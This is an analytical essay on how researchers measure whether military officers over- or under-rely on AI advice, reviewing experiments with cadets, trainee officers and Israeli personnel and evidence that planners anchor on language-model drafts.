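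Including the questions on which the officer and the machine agreed can change whether the officer looks too sceptical or too trusting. Suppose they agreed on another 100 questions, both were wrong on 10 of them, and the officer kept every answer. Under the older way of counting, which 10 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used, those 10 shared mistakes also count as over-reliance. Over-reliance is now 20 out of 50, or 40%, and under-reliance is 30 out of 150, or 20%, so the officer who looked too sceptical before now looks too trusting. Schemmer and colleagues' two measures do not change, because they leave out cases of agreement.

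### Discernment and readiness to follow

Officers might follow a lot of wrong advice because they cannot tell it from right advice, or because they are ready to follow almost any advice. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as spotting a blip on a radar screen, provides a separate measure of each. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong, and bias is the person's general readiness to follow advice.

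sensitivity = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

Here z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. The officer's sensitivity is z(0.50) − z(0.25), or about 0.67, where zero would mean no ability to tell good advice from bad. The officer is biased towards keeping the first answer. With the same sensitivity and a greater readiness to follow advice, the theory predicts that the officer could follow about 50 of the right recommendations and 24 of the wrong ones, and get about 66 answers correct instead of 60. The decisions would be better even though over-reliance would rise from 25% to 60%. This holds only if all mistakes are equally serious. If following wrong advice puts tanks on a bridge that cannot carry them, and ignoring right advice only means an hour's detour, the officer's caution may be wise.

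*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem close to this example. A person who does better with AI than alone, but worse than the AI alone, seems to be relying on it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as relying too much. The framework avoids this contradiction by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and by separating losses due to how often the person follows advice from losses due to which advice they follow. If the officer's maps and reports settled every question, an ideal decision-maker would score 100, or 80 if they followed only 40 recommendations, as the officer did. So half of the officer's 40 mistakes come from following too seldom, and half from choosing the wrong recommendations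 to follow.

Telling the officer how accurate the model is might fix the first fault, while the second calls for better ways to check a particular answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why a researcher should report both faults. In that study, adding explanations to AI advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. They had become more willing to follow the advice, which raises the score whenever enough of it is right.

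### Why a plan has no score

These measures all require knowing which advice was wrong. Raees and Papangelis note that nearly all of them come from tasks with a fixed answer and advice that people either accept or reject, and that few researchers have studied measures suited to generative AI. The measures would work for advice about the bridge's load limit, which has a correct answer. But if the model recommends the ford, and the planners keep the ford, drop the timetable and add a feint at the bridge, they have followed only some of the advice, and no obvious formula gives the proportion. If the staff asks for options and the model offers five, it makes little sense to count the four they don't pick as rejected advice.

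It is also hard to say who relied on the model when its advice passes through several people. A captain may ask the model a question, a major may rewrite the answer, an intelligence officer may object to one paragraph, and a colonel may hear the recommendation without knowing where it came from. The colonel has no initial answer to compare with the final decision, and the captain, who may have one, does not make the decision. The captain also chose what to ask, so the advice already contains some of the captain's own view.

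Outcomes are known late, if at all, because staffs write many plans that no unit carries out, and exercises usually end before anyone knows whether the supplies would have lasted.

### Substitutes and their faults

When researchers have no correct answer to score a plan against, they can ask experienced officers to rate it. Retired brigade commanders can tell a sound scheme of manoeuvre from a hopeless one, but they disagree about plans in between, and they may mark down a plan because it is unusual. *Trust in automated vehicles* lists objectivity, meaning that different evaluators give consistent scores, among the main tests of any measure. Researchers should therefore report how far the raters agreed, and should not tell them which plans had help from a model. Even then, raters may score a plan too highly because it is well written. Ratings also measure only the plan, so a staff that copied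 a good one without reading it would score well.

Researchers can plant errors in the model's draft, such as a false load limit or a unit on the wrong bank of a river, so that there is a known right answer, and then count how many officers catch them. The result applies only to the kinds of error planted, which are usually factual mistakes rather than bad judgements about risk. Finding one error also makes officers more watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with machines that were consistently accurate than with machines whose accuracy varied. A draft with many planted errors may therefore make officers look more careful than they would be with a good model.

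Logs record the questions officers typed, the text they copied and the edits they made. They cost little and don't interrupt anyone. But a log cannot distinguish a paragraph that an officer read closely and approved from one that nobody read, because both appear unchanged in the order. It also misses advice that an officer repeats aloud. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* raises a similar objection to behavioural measures in general, which provide no data when a person does not interact with the system.

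Eye tracking can help show whether an officer read a paragraph, and the simulation company CAE and Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, have used it in a study. It usually needs special hardware, which is awkward in a crowded tent. It also shows where an officer looked but not what the officer thought of it. Someone may stare at a number because it seems wrong or because they are exhausted.

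### What to record in a planning staff

In a good study, each officer would privately write down a preferred course of action, a few estimates such as crossing time and losses, and his or her confidence in them before anyone used the model. The researcher could later see whose view survived. Because writing down a first answer may itself make people more independent, some staffs should skip this step. Others should plan without a model, so that researchers can tell whether its help improved the plans.

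The model's draft would contain a known number of planted errors and, less commonly, some true but unwelcome advice, such as a warning that the preferred ford is too soft to cross. A study that plants only errors can detect over-reliance but not under-reliance. The researcher would also list beforehand the things a competent staff should do without prompting, such as sending someone to look at the ford, and leave some of them out of the draft, because no other part of the design could detect errors of omission.

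The researcher would keep the exact version of the model, every prompt and answer, the edits, and a recording of the discussion, in order to trace a figure from the screen to the signed order. Officers would fill in a short trust questionnaire before, during and after the work. They would also estimate how many of the model's facts they had checked and how many mistakes remained. These estimates are easy to add and resemble one in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), in which participants estimated how many questions they had answered correctly. A count of caught errors would not show that an officer thinks one error is left when there are six. Raters would judge the finished plans without knowing their source, and the researcher would report over-reliance and under-reliance on the checkable parts separately from those ratings.

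The number of staffs in a study matters more than the number of officers, because people who plan together influence each other. Ten staffs of twelve officers provide closer to 10 independent observations than 120. A convincing comparison might need several dozen staffs, each working for a day or more. Few armies will lend that many staffs, which probably helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from individuals answering quick questions with right answers.

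## Do officers trust AI advice too much or too little?

Researchers have run four sets of experiments on AI advice with military participants, and the participants did not simply follow the AI in any of them. American cadets and Australian trainee officers mostly stuck to their own first judgement. Israeli personnel approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human analyst, and senior American officers said they would trust a system less the more civilians it endangered. These results are weaker evidence of too little trust than they seem. In both the cadet and Australian experiments, half of the AI advice was wrong, so ignoring it was sensible. Also, no participant in any of the four sets read anything written by a language model.

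### How often cadets followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment in May 2025 at West Point, which trains many US Army officers. All 236 cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations and earned a little extra credit for taking part. They learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the wing tips and the tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. Ten test pictures followed, each with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After answering, the cadet usually saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change the answer or keep it. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether its advice was right.

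The comparison group was 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had been to university and had done the same task in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country study.

The main results come from the five easier pictures, where participants could check the AI's advice against all three features. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%. Cadets kept their own answer despite right advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. These are shares of all trials with AI advice, so each is about half the rate among trials where people could make the error. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. If half of the advice was right, as the design intended, both groups kept their own answer roughly 90% of the time when the advice was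 right.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier pictures with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept first answer when advice was right | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| As a share of right advice (approximate) | 89% | 90% |

Cadets were recorded as rejecting right advice nine times in ten, but most of those cases probably don't show distrust of the algorithm. The 516 trials are close to the 524 expected if the count included every easier picture on which a cadet got AI advice (236 cadets, five pictures each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions). The count would then include every time the algorithm agreed with the cadet. A cadet who answered "enemy", saw the algorithm answer "enemy" and stayed with "enemy" would be counted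 as rejecting right advice, despite having rejected nothing.

Schemmer and colleagues propose counting only the cases where a person's first answer and the advice disagree. That requires knowing how many first answers were right, which is best estimated from the practice round, where cadets got 77% right and civilians 52%. If both groups did as well on the test pictures, the cadets received correct advice after about 59 wrong first answers and corrected about 29 of them, or half. The civilians received correct advice after about 380 wrong first answers and corrected about 78, or a fifth. By this estimate, the cadets were better than the civilians at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, a difference that the near-identical figures of 44% and 45% don't show.

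The estimate is fragile because it assumes that half of the cadets' trials had correct advice. If the real number were a dozen higher or lower, their figure would move by nearly 20 points. The test pictures also had a time limit, unlike the practice ones, so first answers may have been worse. Kahn and colleagues could settle this from their own data. They acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. Even so, they conclude that people in both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to take correct advice. Neither conclusion is safe while the count includes cases of agreement.

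### Why the cadets did better than the civilians

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets harder to mislead, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two groups differed in several ways that could explain the result.

Skill at the task is the most obvious. With two possible answers, 52% is hardly better than guessing. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take the advice of a system that has supposedly been tested extensively, and will then also follow it when it is wrong. A good part of the civilians' automation bias may therefore have been sensible behaviour by people who knew they were guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap remained. But five pictures are a poor measure of skill, since a person who guesses every time will get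 at least three right half the time.

The groups also answered three years apart, and people's willingness to believe something called an "AI algorithm" may well have changed between 2022 and 2025, as they became familiar with chatbots and their mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of AI. They are right about recognition, but their argument doesn't address willingness to believe the AI. The cadets were also more often men (72%, against 43% of the civilians), and far more of them had a scientific or technical education. All of them came from one American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries including China and Russia.

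One result in the paper's own analysis also counts against the explanation from training. Kahn and colleagues scored every participant on knowledge of AI, experience with it and familiarity with it, and the cadets scored much higher. If that background protected the cadets, participants with higher scores should have followed wrong advice less often, but the scores did not predict how often they followed it. Perhaps the scale is too crude, but the claim about training still rests on a difference between two groups that were already different in other ways.

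Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% of the time when it wasn't, while the description made little difference to civilians. The researchers varied the description at random, so it caused the change in the cadets' behavior, whether or not the comparison is fair. The cadets didn't benefit, because the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often. But a headquarters wants officers who pay attention to test results, provided the tests have been done.

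Little of this would have been apparent from the questionnaire. The cadets scored 0.61 on a general index of trust in AI, and the civilians scored 0.59. Despite the similar scores, the cadets were more likely to call AI dangerous and much less likely to think it more accurate than people.

### When half of the advice is wrong

A recommendation between two options that is right half the time contains no information. A cadet who would have got 77% of the aircraft right alone would have dropped to about 50% by following every recommendation, so ignoring the adviser was the best policy, although nobody told the cadets this. If the adviser had been right 90% of the time, a cadet who ignored it would still have scored 77%, while one who always followed it would have scored 90%. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about whether cadets can resist bad advice, but very little about whether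 they would make good use of a good system.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) and *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) report experiments at the Australian Defence Force Academy that have the same limitation. In 2024 the researchers had 81 trainee officers play a gunner covering a reconnaissance team from a shelter 500 metres away. The trainees fired by clicking a computer mouse, and their orders were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. They watched twelve video clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger appeared carrying a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or a phone. Some clips had text labels in the style of Athena AI, a commercial system that names the objects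 on a screen. The researchers planned to make half the labels wrong.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. After the first 54 trainees, the researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for the other 27. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no detectable effect. In the blurred clips, trainees decided correctly 72.2% of the time with wrong labels, 69.4% with right ones and 66.7% with none. Each gap is about three decisions out of 108, so the odd order is almost certainly chance. An experiment of this size could easily miss an effect of ten percentage points.

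In clear footage of a stranger in military clothing, the trainees decided correctly about 94% of the time when the stranger held a rifle and only 32% of the time when the object was a camera, according to the researchers' model. That means about two in three shot a person holding a camera, probably because the camera had an unusual shape. This estimate is hard to square with Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues' description of the trainees as hesitant to pull the trigger. A correct label would have revealed the right answer, yet the estimated effect of replacing a wrong label with a correct one in these clips was zero. This is the clearest sign in any of the four experiments of people ignoring help they needed, though that is understandable when half of the labels were wrong.

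To explain why the trainees paid so little attention to the labels, Dobos and colleagues point out that they had warned them beforehand that labels could be wrong, and that people tend to prefer what they see for themselves to second-hand information. Many trainees also said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake, which would have come early. They were under no time pressure, and several found the clips slow. They remained overwhelmingly confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones, and were even more confident with the blurred footage than with the clear footage.

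Trainees said wrong labels had a bad effect on their decisions more often in blurred clips (45%) than in clear ones (34%), but the labels did not measurably change whom they shot.

Dobos and colleagues argue more broadly that both optimists and pessimists about AI advice in war assume soldiers will pay attention to it. Optimists expect it to improve decisions and pessimists expect it to corrupt them, but an army might buy the software, train people on it and find that their decisions change little.

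### A machine's word against an analyst's

Half of the advisers in Kahn and colleagues' study were supposedly human, and the cadets changed their answers about as often for the human analyst (6.1%) as for the AI (6.5%). "Algorithm aversion" is therefore a misleading name for what was ordinary reluctance to change one's mind.

*Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, did find a reluctance specific to machines in its Israeli experiments. The project's University of Haifa page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, had earlier suggested that officers might defer to AI intelligence because it seems objective and efficient, or might lean towards people because machines have limits and nobody is accountable for their errors.

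The researchers rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants read about a possible strike and decided whether to approve it. Some received supporting information from a human intelligence officer and others from the AI system. They approved more readily when it came from the human, and Shereshevsky writes that the gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted on his security blog in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". With so many participants, even a modest gap would be statistically significant, so strong evidence of a gap doesn't mean the gap is large.

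The second experiment added explanations. Participants saw three pieces of source data behind the recommendation, according to a reader who summarised the paper beneath Schneier's post. Shereshevsky reports that with this information the gap between human and machine disappeared. According to the abstract, which is a little more cautious, explanations reduced aversion and led people to weigh recommendations more thoughtfully.

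This is the most practical result in the section for a headquarters that wants its officers to use a sound system, and showing people the evidence takes little effort. Whether it improves their decisions is less certain. A strike file has no known correct answer, so the experiments could show that people became as willing to believe the machine as the analyst, but not whether that trust was justified. Explanations may only have made them readier to follow advice, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. The Israeli explanations at least consisted of intelligence that an officer could weigh. When a planner asks a language model why it prefers the ford, the model produces more text, which may not match anything in the engineers' reports.

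The finding of "no automation bias" means that participants gave the system's advice no more weight than a person's. If they had approved 80% of unjustified strikes when an analyst proposed them and 70% when the system did, that would count as algorithm aversion, but it would still be a disaster. Factors unrelated to the adviser also influenced participants. By the same reader's account, those who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives.

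### Approvals in twenty seconds

Journalists have described Israeli personnel approving AI targeting advice with little scrutiny, which seems to conflict with the claim that they are wary of it. Another of Schneier's readers noticed that the paper itself repeats reports that operators of Lavender, the system that listed suspected militants in Gaza, approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Common Dreams, an American news site, quoted an expert who made the same claim. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the software made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The Israeli military says in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* that trained people decide and the AI does not. Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports of decisions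 in seconds.

Even if those reports are right, we can't tell from a quick approval what the officer believed. Someone who distrusts the software may still approve a target in 20 seconds because a superior wants more by evening, or because a colleague is supposed to have checked the file already. The experiments may show what participants believed, but not how they would act in war. Participants knew that researchers would look at their answers, had no commander waiting and killed nobody, and people are most likely to be scrupulous under these conditions. Schneier's reader wondered whether scrutiny had changed their behaviour, and it may have.

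The experiment and the reports do not contradict each other, because the same officers could well be sceptical in a survey and compliant on shift. That would support the view that procedures determine the outcome before the officer decides, and it would mean that measuring officers' attitudes more precisely is of limited use to an army. The systems' logs would be better evidence if they record how many recommendations operators rejected and how many of those later proved sound, but armies have little reason to publish the logs.

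### What senior officers say would earn their trust

Nearly 100 officers at the two war colleges gave more than 800 ratings of Lushenko's hypothetical systems. He explains in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that he chose officers he could easily reach. They do not represent the US military as a whole. On his scale from 0 to 1, 0.5 is neutral.

Most average trust ratings fell between 0.58 and 0.70. Lushenko emphasises the officers' scepticism, and their written comments support this, but their ratings leaned mildly towards trust. The average fell below neutral only at the highest level of civilian deaths, where it was 0.47. Systems that shared control with a person averaged 0.68 and fully autonomous ones 0.59. The officers also gave lower ratings to systems that a person operated entirely by hand, so they wanted the machine to do some of the work. They trusted AI more for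 collecting intelligence than for strikes, and least when it carried out strikes by itself. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 over no regulation, nearly as much as the highest precision did.

The officers' trust did not depend on whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space. Lushenko had expected officers to trust a system more if China or Russia was using it too, but which other countries had adopted it also made no difference.

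That second null result helps to separate trust from support. Trust, as Lushenko uses the word, depends on expecting a technology to perform reliably. Support is approval of having it. An officer can support a system for reasons unrelated to whether it works, such as a rival's head start, so a survey that measures only support would not show whether officers trust AI. One respondent wrote "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but added that AI is a big part of the future. Kahn and colleagues describe a similar pattern in Lushenko's earlier research with Robert Sparrow, in which cadets trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how soldiers should use and supervise it.

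In November 2023 Lushenko gave the same survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at ordinary American universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. This seems at odds with the West Point cadets, who were hard to mislead. The difference could reflect the cadets' institutions or the 18 months between the studies. But the simplest explanation may be that cadets can easily accept errors on a questionnaire, but have a reason to reject them when they can see the aircraft's tail.

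The ratings suggest that officers will welcome a language model's summary of intelligence reports more readily than its proposal for a strike. Officers also responded consistently to precision, but those ratings are less helpful for predicting trust in a language model's advice. One officer wanted better than 95% accuracy before trusting a strike system that had no accountable human. A plan for a river crossing has no accuracy figure, and an officer who looks for one may judge the plan by something else, such as how thorough it seems.

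### From a label on a screen to a draft order

None of these researchers tested a plan written by a language model. The cadets got one word about an aircraft, the trainee gunners got a label, the Israeli participants got intelligence on a single strike, and Lushenko's officers got no advice.

Some of these findings probably carry over to language models. People who have made up their minds from the evidence are hard to shift, so an engineer who has surveyed a bridge will most likely keep her own load limit even if the model's draft gives a different one. Officers seem to respond to what they hear about testing, as the West Point cadets did, and to seeing the sources behind a recommendation, as the Israelis did. Their caution also seems to rise with the number of civilians at risk, at least when they are shown the number, but a draft order may not mention the village where those civilians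 are.

Other features of staff work have the opposite effect. The cadet had an answer before the advice arrived, but a captain who asks the model for a logistics annex starts from its draft. Rejecting that annex late at night takes hours that the staff does not have, while rejecting a label takes one click. The experimenters also marked their advice as advice, whereas a model's figure on page nine of an order looks like every other figure. These differences suggest that the experiments understate how far a tired staff would go along with a model, but this is a guess, and no one has yet shown it with officers.

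An experiment could test whether officers trust AI advice too much or too little without needing an army to lend whole staffs. Researchers could give 200 serving captains and majors 30 short planning problems each, with checkable answers such as march times, fuel needs or whether a route will carry a given vehicle. The same language model would write the advice for everyone, but half of the officers would be told that it came from the model and the other half that it came from a fellow staff officer. Within each half, some would commit to an answer before seeing the advice, and the rest would get the finished draft from the start.

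The advice should be right about 90% of the time, so that following it is usually a good idea. Experimenters tend to avoid such high accuracy because it requires more participants. At 90%, a cadet judging five easy pictures would see an average of 0.5 wrong recommendations, and most cadets would see none. Giving 200 officers 30 items each would produce about 600 pieces of wrong advice, enough to detect a difference as large as the one between the cadets and the civilians, but not one much smaller. For officers who answered before seeing the advice, the researchers would count only the items where the advice disagreed with their answer.

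If officers treated the model's drafts and the colleague's drafts alike, the problem would be how people handle drafts in general, and warnings about AI would do little good. If officers who answered before seeing the draft rejected sound advice, while those who started from the draft copied its mistakes, then officers trust advice too little when they already have a view and too much when they don't. It would then matter a great deal when in the planning they receive the model's draft.

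## Do planners anchor on the first course of action the model offers?

Planners probably stay too close to the first plan a language model gives them, but the only evidence from officers comes from one war game that was not designed to test this. Experiments with civilians also suggest it. In one, people who worked out their own ideas before consulting the model ended up with final ideas that were less similar to the model's, though not clearly better.

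### Why a first draft is hard to leave

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65, an effect Tversky and Kahneman called anchoring.

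They explained it as insufficient adjustment. People start from the number they are given, move towards something more plausible, and stop too soon. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) gives the modern version, in which a fast, unconscious judgement relies on the first piece of information and slower, deliberate thought may then correct it. In the 1990s Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed selective recall instead. When people consider whether the answer might be 65, they recall facts that support it, and those facts are still on their minds when they make their own estimate.

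The two accounts suggest different remedies. Suppose a model's first draft sends the brigade's main force over the ford. If the trouble is insufficient adjustment, the staff will change the timetable and add a feint but keep the ford crossing, and more time should help. If the trouble is selective recall, officers who have read the draft will remember facts that favor the ford, such as the dry week and the thin enemy posts upstream. More time spent on the ford may then only give them more reasons to like it, and they would do better to list the ways the crossing could fail.

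Military planning seems to encourage anchoring. The staff is supposed to develop several options that differ in more than detail, but the model delivers a complete one within minutes, and discarding it means starting again with less time left. Changing course later takes even more work. For example, once the engineers and the artillery have written annexes for crossing a river at a ford, switching to a bridge means rewriting those too.

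Denzel found that a model can also make plans easier to abandon. Because a new framing took little effort, his planners in Japan could produce competing versions and drop the weak ones early. A major may well find it easier to discard a draft that took a minute than one that took all night. But Denzel also warns that a coherent plan can look "good enough" to brief before anyone has decided what matters most. A draft is probably harder to abandon the more other work depends on it.

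A staff can be right to keep the model's first draft, since the ford it proposes may be the best place to cross. The staff has anchored if a different but equally good first draft would have led it to a different plan.

### The War College game of July 2025

On 18 July 2025, officers on the US Army War College's Theater Army Staff Course played a war game set in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. After earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the start. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the players asked Donovan for solutions.

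Donovan's first recommendation ignored resource limits, but it looked sound and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into the game, the players realised they lacked the resources to carry out the plan. One of them still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, who recount the game, relying on the recommendation delayed the necessary changes and nearly led the team to lose.

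The remark is good evidence that one player deferred to the model, but weaker evidence that the draft anchored the whole team, because no other team tackled the same problem without a model or with a different first draft. Staffs also cling to bad plans they wrote themselves. Wilcox and Metcalf do not report how many people played or how long the team took to change course. The team found the flaw within half an hour, which may be quicker than some staffs find flaws in their own plans. The organisers were also already worried about early use of the model, which may have made them more likely to notice problems with it.

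The flaw was predictable, because war gamers at the college had found in a May 2025 game that Donovan gave figures such as movement times without calculating them. Wilcox and Pfaff report that the experiment paid for the licences but could not fund further development, so the system did not improve. A newer model might well have identified the shortage of resources.

The game also casts some doubt on the advice to simply wait before opening the model, because this team waited and still took the first recommendation. Waiting probably helps only if the staff uses the time to write down its own plan.

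### Eight models and 31 professionals

Another military study, *Artificial Intelligence for Unbiased Acquisition Planning* (Last, 2026), shows what a staff might receive if it asked several models for a plan. This master's project at the Naval Postgraduate School used the case of the Joint Common Missile, an American programme to arm four types of aircraft with one new missile. Planners had to choose between developing the whole missile in a single step and developing it in two or three increments, with some capabilities left until later. The programme's draft allowed 48 months for development, while an independent estimate was 72 to 144 months. The Pentagon approved the single-step plan in 2004 and cancelled it about six months later.

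Last gave the case to eight models, 30 times each, and carried nothing over from one run to the next. He compared their choices with those of 31 acquisition professionals whom Robert Mortlock had surveyed for a 2020 paper.

| | Single step | Two increments | Three increments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals (31) | 7 (23%) | 13 (42%) | 11 (35%) |
| Model runs (240) | 231 (96%) | 9 (4%) | 0 |

Seven of the eight models chose the single step and accepted the 48-month schedule every time. All nine exceptions came from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

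Last measures the variety of answers with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers that went to each option. If the three options were equally popular, H would be 1.585 bits. It was 1.54 for the professionals and 0.23 for the models. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally popular options that would produce the same H. That number is 2.9 for the professionals and 1.2 for the models.

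The comparison with people is not entirely fair. The professionals were master's students who had discussed the benefits of developing weapons in increments just before the survey, and the models had no such discussion. The cancellation also does not prove that a single step was the wrong choice in general, because it is one programme judged with hindsight, and none of the 31 professionals proposed the version that the services eventually adopted.

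Last describes the models as anchoring on the 48-month schedule, which was part of the first full set of credible figures in the case. He also suggests that they favoured whatever most of the documents supported, and most came from the programme's side. Every model received the documents in the same order, so his data cannot separate these explanations. None of the professionals saw a model's answer, so the study also cannot show whether people anchor on one. It does suggest that if a headquarters collects thirty answers from one model, they may amount to little more than one opinion.

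### Three options that are really one

A staff that asks for three options in a single request may get more variety than Last did, because the model can make each option differ from the one before, though Last did not test this. But options that look different can still depend on the same crucial assumption. A model might suggest that the brigade rush the bridge at night, at dawn behind smoke, or while engineers fake a crossing at the ford, and all three plans would fail if the enemy blew up the bridge.

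If there is a 30% chance that the enemy does so, the staff has a 30% chance of being left with no workable option. If one plan instead relied on the bridge, one on the ford and one on a pontoon, and each had an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance of losing all three would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

The usual comparison of options would not reveal the problem, because the officers would be scoring three plans that all cross at the bridge. They would argue about darkness and smoke, then recommend one. The colonel could choose between night and dawn but not where to cross, which is probably the most important decision in the operation. Denzel similarly worries that planning with AI will produce "plausible constructs that obscure where judgment is required".

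Editing a draft may not restore the missing variety. In the experiments reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), the AI's first drafts were on average 43% more alike in meaning than the texts people finally submitted. In the first study, the extra similarity in wording had almost disappeared by the time people finished. But texts written with AI remained more alike overall than texts written without it. A staff could therefore rewrite most of the sentences in a model's plan and still keep its main idea, and a commander who saw the heavy edits might wrongly conclude that the idea was the staff's own.

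### A brigade that drew its own plan

In April 2026 the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI throughout its planning at the Joint Readiness Training Center, where Army brigades fight a practice war against a resident opposing force. *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), a Modern War Institute article by three captains on the brigade's staff, describes how the brigade used it.

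The staff fed the division's order into an AI tool that picked out tasks, constraints and deadlines, and within an hour the staff had sent its battalions a warning order. Another tool drafted the mission analysis. The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer then developed the course of action without AI, working out the concept by hand at a map. The plans officer talked it through aloud for 20 minutes while software transcribed him, and 30 minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order.

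The officers also kept the commander's intent, the choice of decisive operation, the authority to fire, the acceptance of risk and the signing of orders for themselves. But the executive officer, who runs the staff, tested the plan by having AI write awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early.

The brigade produced three full orders in about 23 hours each. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters that the staff had put the time it saved into war-gaming, which took a little over four hours on average. In Wright's (2026) transcript, *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*, Bell says he kept language models out of course of action development because they don't really understand three-dimensional space. The captains' reason was that this step depends on tactical imagination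 and on the commander's sense of acceptable risk. Better models could make Bell's reason obsolete but would not much affect the captains' reason.

This way of working removes the most obvious anchor, because the planners had no course of action from a model to stay close to. But the mission analysis still began from an AI draft. The captains write that a staff with a structured draft under deadline behaves "fundamentally differently" from one facing empty paragraphs. They mean this as praise, but a ready draft and a deadline are also conditions in which people anchor.

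Section chiefs caught wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that mark an advance), invented control measures and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains report only mistakes in what the drafts contained, not omissions, which are harder to spot and could carry over from the AI's mission analysis into a plan drawn by hand. They were also describing their own work, and no brigade planned the same operation without AI for comparison.

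### Changing the order of work

Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before "running it by" a model. The most direct evidence for this advice comes from *Timing Matters* (2025), an experiment in which 60 people generated ideas for a piece of writing. Half used a language model from the start, and half worked out their own ideas before using it. Those who started with the model averaged 0.90 on a score of similarity to the model's ideas, against 0.65 for those who thought first. Those who thought first also wrote more supporting ideas (5.6 against 3.9), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The two groups' ideas were about equally diverse.

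The result supports planners thinking before they consult the model if they want it as a second source of ideas. It does not show that the ideas were better. An officer planning a river crossing also has a map, a deadline and professional training, which these writers did not have.

Thinking first also has a drawback, because the staff's own idea can become the anchor, particularly if the colonel has said early on that he likes the bridge. That idea can also anchor the model. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten language models that searched for evidence before answering. Swapping the order of two documents on the first page of results, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer, shifted the conclusions of nine models by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, the researchers could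 detect an effect in only one. A staff that wants an independent opinion should therefore give the model the division's order and the intelligence reports together, and hold back its own preferred plan until the model has answered.

Another remedy is to have each officer write down an option before they meet, so that the group does not start from the most senior person's idea or the most polished one. Generating the model's answers separately seems to help less. In Last's tests, every run started afresh, and seven models from five companies still gave the same answer every time, so asking a second model may add little. A model also may not fill a gap in the papers it receives, as when students and Donovan both overlooked Taiwan in an exercise in July 2025. It is probably better to ask for an option that has to differ, such as a plan that does not use the bridge. Denzel goes further and wants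 staffs to show the commander several framings and where each one fails. This takes more reading, and so far the only evidence for it is the experience of one headquarters.

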